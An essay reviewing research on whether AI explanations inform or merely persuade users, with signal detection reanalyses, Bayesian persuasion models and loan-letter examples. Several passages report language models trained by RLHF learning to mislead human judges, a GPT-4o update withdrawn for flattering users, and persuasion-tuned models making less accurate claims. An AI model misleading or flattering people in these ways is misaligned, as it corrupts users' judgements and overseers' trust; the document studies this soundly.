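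Kuhn concludes that many people don't clearly separate a theory from the evidence for it. But Brem and Rips (2000), in *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Argument*, point out that the people Kuhn interviewed had no statistics with them and had to say something, so they may have used explanations instead. When Brem and Rips asked people to imagine that they could get any information they liked, more of them named genuine evidence. People therefore seem able to tell explanations from evidence, and to rely on a plausible explanation mainly when they have nothing better.

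If Brem and Rips are right, the problem is especially serious for people who receive automated decisions, because they rarely have any evidence about what a model did. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that people who have just changed jobs often have unexpected expenses and fall behind on their payments. She can easily imagine this happening to her. Nothing in the story shows that the model used her job tenure, or that new jobs lead to defaults among the bank's customers, but she may accept both because she has no other evidence.

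### An excuse for errors

Explaining why a system might make mistakes can increase people's trust in it. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs of countryside with the help of an automated aid. They expected the aid to be good, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Students who also learned why the aid might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more, including when it didn't deserve their trust.

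Part of this response was reasonable. Without the explanation, a student might see one obvious mistake, conclude that the aid was broken and ignore its good advice afterward. If she knows that the aid sometimes mistakes a shadow for a person, such a mistake no longer looks like a sign that it could fail anywhere. She could also check the aid more carefully in shady scenes and less carefully elsewhere.

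But knowing why an aid makes errors is different from knowing how often it makes them. The explanation that shadows cause the errors would apply equally to an aid that gets one photograph in a hundred wrong because of shadows and one that gets every third photograph wrong. The students who trusted a poor aid seem to have treated an understandable mistake as a less serious one. A loan officer could do the same if he were told that a model "sometimes struggles with self-employed applicants" but not how often.

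This result is a problem for the view that people need only causes, not justifications. The students heard a true causal account of the aid's mistakes, which would normally count as an explanation, but they concluded from it that the aid deserved to be believed.

### What people's preferences get right

Not all of the evidence suggests that people are gullible. In *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* (2015), Vasilyeva and Lombrozo varied how strongly a cause and an effect were correlated and whether people read about a mechanism connecting them. People's ratings of how good an explanation was depended on both. These ratings depended more on the mechanism, and less on the correlation, than their judgements of the cause's strength did.

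If people prefer a mechanism to a bare correlation, they should not be satisfied by just anything after "because". They should find "people with short job tenure default more often" less satisfying than an account of why this happens. Miller's survey supports the same conclusion. But the preference protects people from inadequate explanations only if they can tell whether the mechanism is real, and the people Kuhn interviewed were very good at inventing mechanisms.

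*Motivated to Learn* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2022) reports five studies of how satisfaction with an explanation relates to learning. People were more satisfied when they thought they had learned something useful from the explanation, but tests of what they had actually learned gave only tenuous evidence of a link with satisfaction. People also liked irrelevant scientific detail because they thought it had taught them something.

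The studies also raise a difficulty for Nguyen, because people who were more satisfied with an explanation were more curious about related questions. Satisfaction therefore doesn't always end inquiry, though it could still end a particular line of inquiry. Someone who is pleased to learn that her debts lowered her credit score may become curious about how credit scoring works in general and never ask whether the figure for her debts is correct.

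In the pension study, by contrast, people's ratings were somewhat related to their performance. Those who made smaller errors in the test rated the practice session more highly (a correlation of −0.39 between rating and error) and felt that the explanations had helped them more (−0.32). How much they liked the program itself was almost unrelated to their errors (−0.07). But people gave these ratings after seeing their test results, and some may have thought better of the explanations because they had earned more money.

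### When acceptance becomes careless

People are probably less careful when being wrong would do them little harm. The usual evidence for this is the copier experiment, which is too small to prove much, but the idea is still plausible because people have limited attention and good reason to save it for decisions that matter to them. A loan officer handling his fortieth application of the day, for example, loses little if he wrongly refuses one.

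Distraction may do less than one would expect to make people overrate their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor asked 262 students to rate how well they could explain events in their country's history, and distracted some of them with memory tasks and time pressure. The distraction had no direct effect on the illusion of explanatory depth, which is the tendency to overrate how well one can explain something. Students who did badly on the memory tasks overrated their understanding more, but the researchers had not planned this analysis, and people with weaker memories might differ in other ways.

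A habit of checking one's first answer seems to help people avoid overrating their understanding. Psychologists measure this habit with questions like this: if soup and crackers cost $4.50 together, and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers, how much do the crackers cost? The answer is 25 cents, but most people first think of 50. Gaviria and Corredor report that people who do well on such questions overrate their understanding less, both in their own study and in earlier work by Fernbach and colleagues.

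Feedback and knowledge of the subject probably matter more than either. Participants who saw their mistakes after every answer were no more satisfied with empty explanations than with none, and the neuroscience experts were not impressed by irrelevant talk of the brain. An engineer who tests a model every day has both. The officer gets some feedback, but it comes late and only on the loans he grants.

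The applicant has neither, although she has more at stake than the officer or the engineer. She will probably read the bank's letter several times and think hard about it. But if the reason given is that her debts are too high for a loan of this size, and she does have debts, she cannot tell from the letter that the bank has counted one of them twice.

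## Measuring whether an explanation informs or only persuades

The bank can test its letter before sending it. It could give volunteers some applicants' files and letters, with a debt counted twice in half of the files, and see who notices the error. It could also ask the volunteers what an applicant would have to change to get the loan, or ask them to predict the model's decisions on new files. These tests all measure what people can do after reading the letter.

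Researchers often ask people how they feel about an explanation instead. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) write in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that much of the field has come to rely on users' own reports of trust and experience. They note that Hoffman and colleagues proposed such measures of satisfaction, trust and understanding. On a satisfaction scale, users rate how well they feel they now understand. These ratings are easy to collect, and they matter because people may ignore a system whose explanations annoy them. But a letter that only persuades the applicant can get the same rating as one that informs her.

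Ratings can even favour the less complete account. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025) showed 129 people explanations of film recommendations. Some explanations mentioned only a film's good points, and others included its bad points too. People rated the positive-only explanations higher for trust, transparency, effectiveness and satisfaction. Effectiveness was also only a rating, so the study doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone choose a better film.

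### Rating a book twice

In 2005, Bilgic and Mooney tested whether an explanation gives people the right impression of a book. People rated a book after seeing only the explanation for recommending it, then rated it again after seeing the book itself. If the first rating was higher, the explanation had oversold the book.

Gedikli et al. report that explanations based on how similar users had rated an item were good at promoting books but made it harder for people to judge a book's true quality. The chart that users of Herlocker and colleagues' film recommender found most persuasive was of this kind. Bilgic and Mooney then introduced a different style, based on keywords.

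An evaluation needs to measure both how far explanations raise people's expectations and how well those expectations separate good books from bad ones. The average gap between the two ratings measures only the first. If someone eventually gives three books 1, 3 and 5 stars, explanations that led her to expect 3 stars for each would have an average gap of zero, but they wouldn't help her choose which book to buy. If she eventually gives the books 1, 2 and 4 stars after explanations led her to expect 2, 3 and 5, the explanations oversold every book by a star, but she could still use them to choose because they put the books in the right order.

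### The explanation people preferred

Buçinca and colleagues compared people's preferences with their decisions. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI also gave an answer each time and was wrong on six meals. It explained its answers for half of the meals by listing the main ingredients it had recognised, and for the other half by showing four photographs of meals it considered similar.

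Of the 65 people who saw explanations, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, 65% trusted it more and 68% found it more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with the photographs and only 48% of the time with the ingredients. A photograph of sweet potato fries next to a plate of churros makes the mistake easy to see. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with either kind of explanation (78% and 81%). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, so a researcher who looked only at that would have missed the difference when the AI was wrong, because three quarters of its answers were right.

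In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer instead of judging the meal themselves. This time 62% preferred the photographs, although people predicted correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that predicting a system's answers is a misleading substitute for making real decisions with its help. They suspect the prediction task forces people to study explanations that they could skip when making a decision.

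This is a good reason not to use prediction tests to find out whether a loan officer will decide well. But an engineer may need to predict what the model will do with other files, so the prediction test is the realistic one for her.

### Separating two effects of an explanation

When people have to accept or reject a system's answers, *signal detection theory* offers a way to separate informing from persuading. Let H be the share of right answers that people accept, and F the share of wrong answers that they accept. The two measures are

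d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

The theory supposes that each answer gives the reader a stronger or weaker impression of being right, and that she accepts it if the impression passes some threshold. Right answers make a stronger impression on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The first measure, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages. It measures how well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones, and it is zero if they can't. The other measure, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means that readers accept answers readily.

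Suppose people accept 60% of a system's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so d′ is 0.51 and c is 0. The designers add a confident paragraph to each answer, and people now accept 75% of the right answers and 57% of the wrong ones. d′ is still about 0.5, while c has fallen to −0.43, so the paragraph has only persuaded people, even though the designers could truthfully report that people accept more right answers. If the paragraph had instead led people to accept 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, d′ would have risen to 1.05 with c still at 0, and it would have only informed them.

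A d′ of 0.5 is low. If half of the answers are right and c is 0, people with a d′ of 0.5 judge about 60% of answers correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. With a d′ of 2, they would judge 84% correctly.

These formulas give a d′ of 1.10 and a c of −0.22 for the photographs in the meal experiment, and a d′ of 0.83 and a c of −0.46 for the lists of ingredients. People who saw ingredients were more inclined to agree with the AI and apparently somewhat worse at telling when it was right. The figures are approximate because people could also judge the meals themselves and may have agreed with the AI by coincidence.

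### Explanations of exam answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people judged answers to problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school and knew enough to follow an argument about physics, chemistry or mathematics, but usually not enough to solve the problem or check the answer themselves. Each person saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and lost 25 cents of a bonus for each one they misjudged.

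Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's chain of thought, or *reasoning trace*, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The remaining two groups saw text by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which received the problem and R1's answer. For one group it argued that the answer was correct, and for the other it gave arguments on both sides. The results below include d′ and c, calculated from the published percentages:

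| What people saw | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". The fall in c supports "persuasive", since people who saw either accepted answers more readily than people who saw only the answer. But the figures don't support "not informative". Palod and colleagues regard arguments on both sides as the only format that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, yet the d′ for that format is 0.54, slightly below the trace's 0.57, which is the highest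 in the table. The d′ values therefore give no reason to call the arguments on both sides informative but not the trace.

They base their conclusion on which format led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did. They write that only the two-sided arguments passed this test, but in their results the summary passed too. With the summary, people accepted 66.0% of right answers and 51.0% of wrong ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% with the answer alone. The test is also a poor one, because an explanation can both inform people and make them more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. The two effects add up for right answers and cancel out for wrong ones. This seems to have happened with the trace, which raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged.

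A one-sided argument can help readers judge whether an answer is right, even when its writer was told to defend that answer. A defence of a wrong answer to a mathematics problem has to include a false step, and a reader with school mathematics may notice that the argument is strained. This would explain the higher d′, though the study didn't test it.

### How much 25 people can show

These differences could easily be due to chance. If n is the number of answers behind a percentage p, and φ is the height of the bell curve at z(p), the variance of z(p) is approximately

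p(1 − p) / (n × φ²)

With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, each d′ has a standard error of just over 0.18, and the difference between two d′ values has a standard error of about 0.26. The trace's advantage over the answer alone is 0.42. If the trace made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about one time in ten. The changes in c are about as uncertain relative to their size. These standard errors are only rough, because the formula treats every judgement as independent, although each person made eight.

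Palod and colleagues ran their own significance tests, using a model that allowed for differences between people and between problems. They compared every other format with the two-sided arguments, but never compared the one-sided explanation or the trace with the answer alone, which is the comparison needed to show that these formats persuade without informing. Of twelve comparisons of how people judged the answers, two were significant. People judged answers less accurately when they saw only the answer than when they saw arguments on both sides (p = 0.032), and they were more likely to accept a wrong answer after a one-sided explanation than after a two-sided one (p = 0.017). The second result is the best evidence in the study that a one-sided explanation can mislead, but it is modest evidence, because twelve tests will sometimes produce a significant result by chance.

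The study is therefore too small to show that traces inform people, and also too small to show that they don't.

### False trust

Palod and colleagues mainly measured *false trust*, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest when people saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided explanation, 41.9% for the trace and 40.9% for the two-sided arguments. These results contradict their introduction, where they write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. They suggest in a footnote that people who saw only the answer knew too little to tell right from wrong. That is probably true, but it also means that the explanations helped people somewhat.

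False trust also depends on how often the system is right. If q is the share of its answers that are right,

false trust = F(1 − q) / [Hq + F(1 − q)]

In this study q was 50%. If people accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers from a system that was right 95% of the time, false trust with the answer alone would fall from 47.3% to about 4.5%. People would be no better at spotting mistakes, and d′ would stay at 0.16. A company could therefore report very low false trust for a useless explanation if its system rarely made mistakes.

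### Which account people found helpful

After each answer, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes in 83.0% of cases for the one-sided explanation, 72.4% for the two-sided arguments, 64.0% for the summary and 56.5% for the trace.

The one-sided explanation ranked first, but a different model wrote it, having seen only the problem and the answer, so it had no information about how R1 had reached that answer. R1 itself produced the trace before answering, though tests of faithfulness give reason to doubt that such traces are complete. People seem to have rated how easy the accounts were to follow. In the example that Palod and colleagues reproduce, the one-sided explanation is a tidy proof, while in the trace R1 keeps stopping to check a step it has already taken.

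People's ratings of the trace were closely related to whether they accepted the answer, but much less to whether the answer was right. Counts reconstructed from the published percentages show that when people found a trace helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones (d′ of about 0.2). When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones (d′ of about 0.8). The samples are small, and people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong. Still, a designer who kept only the traces people found helpful would be keeping the ones with which people were worse at catching mistakes.

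Whether people could already solve the problem may have mattered too. Among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, those who saw the trace judged the answer correctly 58.9% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who saw only the answer. Among people who said they knew the solution at once, those who saw the trace did worse, at 63.6% compared with 80.0%. A long trace might distract someone who already knows the answer, but these groups are small, and the people in them may have differed in other ways.

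### Explanations and sources

A larger experiment fits the phrase "persuasive but not informative" better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions with answers from an imaginary AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The explanations were justifications. For example, one supported an answer about Brazil's share of South America's population by citing both populations.

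| What people saw | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. The size of the changes in d′ and c is what matters here.

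Adding an explanation lowered c by 0.25, about three times the standard error of the difference, but raised d′ by 0.17, only about one standard error. People clearly became more willing to accept Theta's answers, but they may not have become any better at judging them. Adding sources, by contrast, raised d′ by 0.49, again about three standard errors, and hardly changed c.

People's ratings did not reflect this difference. On a seven-point scale, people rated whether Theta had justified its answer well. Adding an explanation raised the average from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones, so people found the justifications of right and wrong answers about equally good. The explanations also made people less curious. Without an explanation or sources, 71.4% of people who saw a right answer wrote a follow-up question, but with an explanation only 28.2% did. The drop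 was nearly as large for wrong answers, where another question would have been more useful.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not account for the whole gap. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or useless links might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy than it is.

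People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation visibly contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it didn't (83.3%). One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three explanations had such contradictions, and their questions may have differed in other ways. But the result suggests why explanations might inform people more about an exam problem than about a fact. A reader can check whether one step in a calculation follows from another, but if both population figures were wrong and consistent with each other, she would have to look them up to find the error.

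Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its responses included a more or less faithful account of how it had arrived at its answer. This resembles the high ratings for the one-sided exam explanations, because in both studies many people took an argument for an answer to be a report of what had produced it.

### Longer explanations

Explanations can also persuade people by being longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. In one set of experiments, with 179 participants, the researchers varied the length of the text. For GPT-3.5, one of the models, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones had 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence,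 such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. But there was no sign that the extra text helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, here the chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement of confidence, where guessing would give 0.5. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, these correspond to a d′ of about 0.14 and 0.25. The difference is too small to show that long explanations made people worse at judging answers.

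The models' explanations left out useful information about whether their answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues calculated each model's confidence in its answer from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. This confidence distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and newer ones may express uncertainty differently.

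Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high confidence. In these cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A statement of confidence is only a justification, but unlike the bank's 95%, it changes from case to case, so it can help people decide which answers to doubt.

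For the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answers, and better-matched wording did not make these answers more accurate. Most participants did not know enough to replace an answer they doubted with a better one.

### Warnings about weak answers

The most encouraging result comes from a study of *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a language model looks up documents and uses them to write its answer. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) showed people pairs of responses to the same question. One response was based on relevant passages that covered the topic well. The other either covered only part of the topic or was written by a model without using any documents. People said which response they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and answered again.

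They trusted the better response more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 cases, they switched from preferring the worse response to preferring the better one. Their comments suggest that many at first preferred the weaker response because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and that specific examples made a response seem trustworthy whether or not the examples were accurate.

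The explanations in this study helped participants a lot. They stated what was wrong with the weaker response, for instance that it had "no traceable origin", and either gave supporting passages for the better one or noted that it covered several aspects of the topic. Participants had only to believe these labels, not find a flaw in an argument themselves. Seeing the same pair twice may also have suggested to them that the researchers expected a different answer. Six of the 21 participants made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

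The experiment shows that people will change their minds when a system admits a weakness. But every label Łajewska and Balog used was true, so their results can't show whether people judged the labels or simply obeyed them. To find out, researchers would have to attach some of the warnings to the better response and count how many people still preferred it.

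## The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness in design

Designers of explanations give up accuracy either to help readers follow an account or to get them to agree with the system's answer. Either way, the explanation is shorter and tidier than a full description of what the system did, and a designer can easily mistake one aim for the other.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) names five purposes of explanations: winning acceptance for a system, justifying single decisions, revealing faulty reasoning, improving the model, and helping people learn over the long term. It also points out that an account detailed enough for a developer may overwhelm an ordinary user, while a simplified one may not satisfy a regulator. A bank that refuses a loan can write different versions for these readers, but this doesn't resolve the conflict between winning acceptance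 and revealing faulty reasoning, because the applicant is the reader in both cases. A letter that helps her find the bank's mistake also makes her less likely to accept the refusal.

### A test for harmless simplification

A simplification is harmless if the reader would make the same decisions and predictions after understanding the full account. Suppose the bank's letter tells the applicant only that she would have got the loan if she had owed £4,000 less. It leaves out her job tenure, her payment history and the age of her accounts. The omission does no harm if she just wants to reapply, because with the full list of factors she would still pay off £4,000 and still be right to expect a score of 600.

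But suppose she is also about to change jobs, and the model takes 15 points off anyone who has just started a new one. The letter leads her to expect a score of 600, but she will get 585. If she had known about the deduction, she would have paid off £7,000 or kept her job until she had the loan. The omission would not have harmed a reader who was staying in the same job, so a designer has to know what readers are likely to do with the account.

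The bank could run the test with the same kinds of task that show whether a letter is informative. Some volunteers would get the short letter, and others would get the full account, with enough time and help to understand it. If the model is too complex for anyone to work through, the bank could instead compare the short-letter readers' predictions with the model's decisions. Some of the files should contain mistakes, because a letter that omits only the details that would expose a mistake would pass a test that used only correct files.

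The direction of the differences also helps distinguish simplification from persuasion. Leaving out details for brevity will make some readers too willing to accept an answer and others too reluctant. If nearly all the differences are towards acceptance, the account is persuading people, even if its designer didn't intend it to.

Checking that every sentence is true would not be enough. Martens and colleagues note that a single output can have several satisfactory explanations, and Bove and colleagues warn that someone whose interests conflict with the user's can pick whichever suits them, for example to make an unfair decision look reasonable. If the model also took 20 points off the applicant for her age, the bank could truthfully tell her that a smaller debt would have changed the decision, or that a different age would have. By mentioning only the debt, the bank would avoid a complaint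 about age discrimination. That letter fails the test, because the full account would have led her to complain.

### Persuading a rational reader

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a careful reader can be persuaded even if she knows what the designer wants and allows for it. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can choose how to investigate but must report the result honestly. He chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones.

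Out of 100 defendants, this investigation incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows exactly how it works, concludes that an incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, and convicts all 60. If the investigation had revealed who was guilty, she would have convicted 30.

A designer of explanations can do the same. Suppose that half of a system's answers are right, and that a user gains 2 by accepting a right answer, loses 3 by accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing if she rejects it. If an answer is right with probability p, accepting it gains her on average

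2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

which is positive only if p is above 60%. With no further information p is 50%, so she rejects every answer. The designer, who wants her to accept, now attaches a convincing account to every right answer and to two thirds of the wrong ones.

Out of 600 answers, 300 right ones and 200 wrong ones get a convincing account. An answer with such an account therefore has a 60% chance (300/500) of being right, which is just enough for the user to accept it.

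| Which answers get a convincing account | Answers accepted | User's average gain per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
| All the right ones and two thirds of the wrong ones | 83% | 0 |
| Only the right ones | 50% | 1 |

The designer has raised acceptance from 0 to 83% with no net benefit to the user. She gains 2 on each of the 300 right answers she accepts and loses 3 on each of the 200 wrong ones. Full disclosure would have gained her 2 for every right answer, an average of 1 across all answers.

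More generally, if a share q of the answers is right and the user accepts at a confidence of t, with q below t, the designer can attach convincing accounts to a share

q(1 − t) / [(1 − q)t]

of the wrong answers, and the user will accept a share q/t of all answers.

These accounts contain information, but it doesn't help the user. When an account is missing, she knows the answer is wrong, and she accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. The accounts would therefore look informative in a study that measured only how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. But she would have rejected the 100 answers without accounts anyway, and for the other 500 she is no better off accepting than rejecting. To find out whether an explanation helps, a designer also has to measure what users gain from the decisions they make with it.

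### What the example assumes

The user and the designer both start with the correct belief that half of the answers are right. The user knows the rule for attaching accounts, the designer follows it, and the user has no other evidence. At exactly 60%, she is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she accepts. This assumption matters little, because the designer could make her prefer accepting by convincing her of very slightly fewer wrong answers.

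Software is more likely than a salesman to stick to a rule, because a program treats every answer the same way unless someone changes it. But few users know the rule, and the research reviewed by Kamenica (2019) concerns decision-makers who understand how the information is generated and respond to it rationally. If the designer attached convincing accounts to all 600 answers, a user who knew this would learn nothing from them and go back to rejecting every answer. A user who still believed in the old rule would accept every answer and lose 0.5 per answer on average.

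The designer must also know which answers are right, and could then simply remove the wrong ones. A real system can at best estimate this. Suppose it can sort its answers into two equal groups, one with 70% right and the other with 30%. It can then attach convincing accounts to every answer in the better group and a third of those in the worse one. The user accepts these answers because 60% of them are right, but they make up only 67% of the total instead of 83%. She still gains nothing, whereas she would gain 0.25 per answer if the system showed her which group each answer was in.

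*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) questions the assumption that the persuader knows exactly what the other person would gain or lose. Not knowing this can make a designer more honest. If some users lose 4 from a wrong answer instead of 3, they accept an answer only if they are at least 67% confident in it, and the accounts described above would persuade none of them. To persuade them too, the designer can attach convincing accounts to only half of the wrong answers. The users who lose 3 then gain 0.25 per answer, because the designer was trying to persuade users who are harder to convince.

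Real people also make mistakes in their reasoning. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies a judge who follows a rule from the economist David Grether:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. When α and β both equal 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem. When α is below 1, people give too little weight to what they knew before, which psychologists call *base-rate neglect*.

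If only 30% of a system's answers are right, a rational user with the same gains and losses as before will accept an answer with a convincing account if such accounts are at least 3.5 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. The designer can therefore attach them to 29% of the wrong answers, and the user breaks even. A user with α = ½ and β = 1 requires a ratio of only 2.3, so the designer can attach them to 44% of the wrong answers, and this user loses about 0.32 per answer.

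Persuading such a user in two steps works even better. If the first message contains no information, like the empty explanations in the photocopier experiment, her confidence still rises from 30% to about 40%, because she again gives too little weight to her starting point. A convincing account in the second message can then accompany 54% of the wrong answers. In the paper's version of the prosecutor example, persuading in steps helps the prosecutor only when the judge's α is below 1.

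### Evidence that the aims conflict

The model shows that a designer can win agreement without helping anyone. Experiments on several kinds of system suggest that designers often do this unintentionally.

In 2012, Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff published four studies of explanations for recommended films and cameras. They expected personalised explanations, which mentioned features the user cared about, to help people choose better. Instead, these explanations were worse at helping people judge how much they would like an item, although people were sometimes more satisfied with them. One possible reason is that a sentence about a user's favourite actor pleases her but leaves out what determines whether she will enjoy the film.

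Developers of language models create a similar conflict when they reward a model for answers that people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested the effect of this training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on models that are now old. The models answered questions about long texts and wrote short programs, and people had a few minutes to judge whether each result was correct. Training made the models better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks, and the judges approved a larger share of the wrong results than before. They might have caught more errors with more time, but most users don't spend longer on an answer either.

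In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Flattering people is different from defending a wrong answer convincingly, but in both cases the model learned to produce what people liked because training rewarded it.

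A 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had tens of thousands of people in the UK discuss political issues with language models. The most effective ways to make the models persuasive were to train them for persuasion and to instruct them to fill their arguments with facts and evidence. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate. This doesn't prove that the false claims were what persuaded people. A model that makes more claims per minute may convince people by the amount of apparent evidence, and may also run out of true claims to make. The result is much the same for a listener, who can't check 20 claims in a short conversation.

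### Evidence for and against every option

Several designs try to inform people even if that makes them less likely to agree. The simplest is to argue both sides. In Palod and colleagues' study of exam answers, people who read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, though they found these arguments helpful less often than one-sided ones.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that the system should often give no answer. He compares two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, and gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you suggest. In Miller's view, most explainable AI resembles Bluster. Even an explanation of why the system chose A instead of B is a form of persuasion, because it presents only the evidence for A and against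 B.

Miller calls his alternative *evaluative AI*. He sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without ranking them. A doctor who selects one sees which features of the lesion support it and which count against it. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. A system that only defends its own recommendation does not help them find that evidence.

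Evaluative AI can still persuade, because someone decides which three diagnoses the doctor sees and what counts as evidence. A doctor may never consider a correct diagnosis that the tool has filtered out. Miller's paper contains no experiment, and he concedes that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. He also expects his approach to demand more mental effort and to be less popular. Only three of more than 100 people at one of his talks preferred Bluster, but choosing a friend in a story takes no effort. Miller cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people least liked the designs that best stopped them from following wrong advice. He recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make rarely enough to have time for it.

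Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) later tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI*. They asked 302 people to judge whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each of 12 houses. One group also saw a model's prediction and the evidence for and against it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels.

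Le and colleagues calculated the *weight of evidence* that each fact x gives to an option h:

weight = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

For example, suppose that 40% of high-priced houses are in a good location, compared with 10% of other houses. The ratio is 4, and the weight is its natural logarithm, about 1.4. A positive weight supports the option, and a negative one counts against it. If one house in three is high-priced, the odds that a house is high-priced are 1 to 2 before considering its location. A good location multiplies those odds by 4, to 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. The model adds the weights of the six facts as if they were independent. This can exaggerate the evidence, because a well-built house probably also has a good kitchen.

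The model was wrong about half of the houses. The table shows how often people chose the same price as the model. The last column gives a rough d′, calculated from the published averages, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

| What people saw | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82% | 74% | 0.28 |
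| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 59% | 54% | 0.12 |
| Evidence for all three prices | 76% | 53% | 0.61 |

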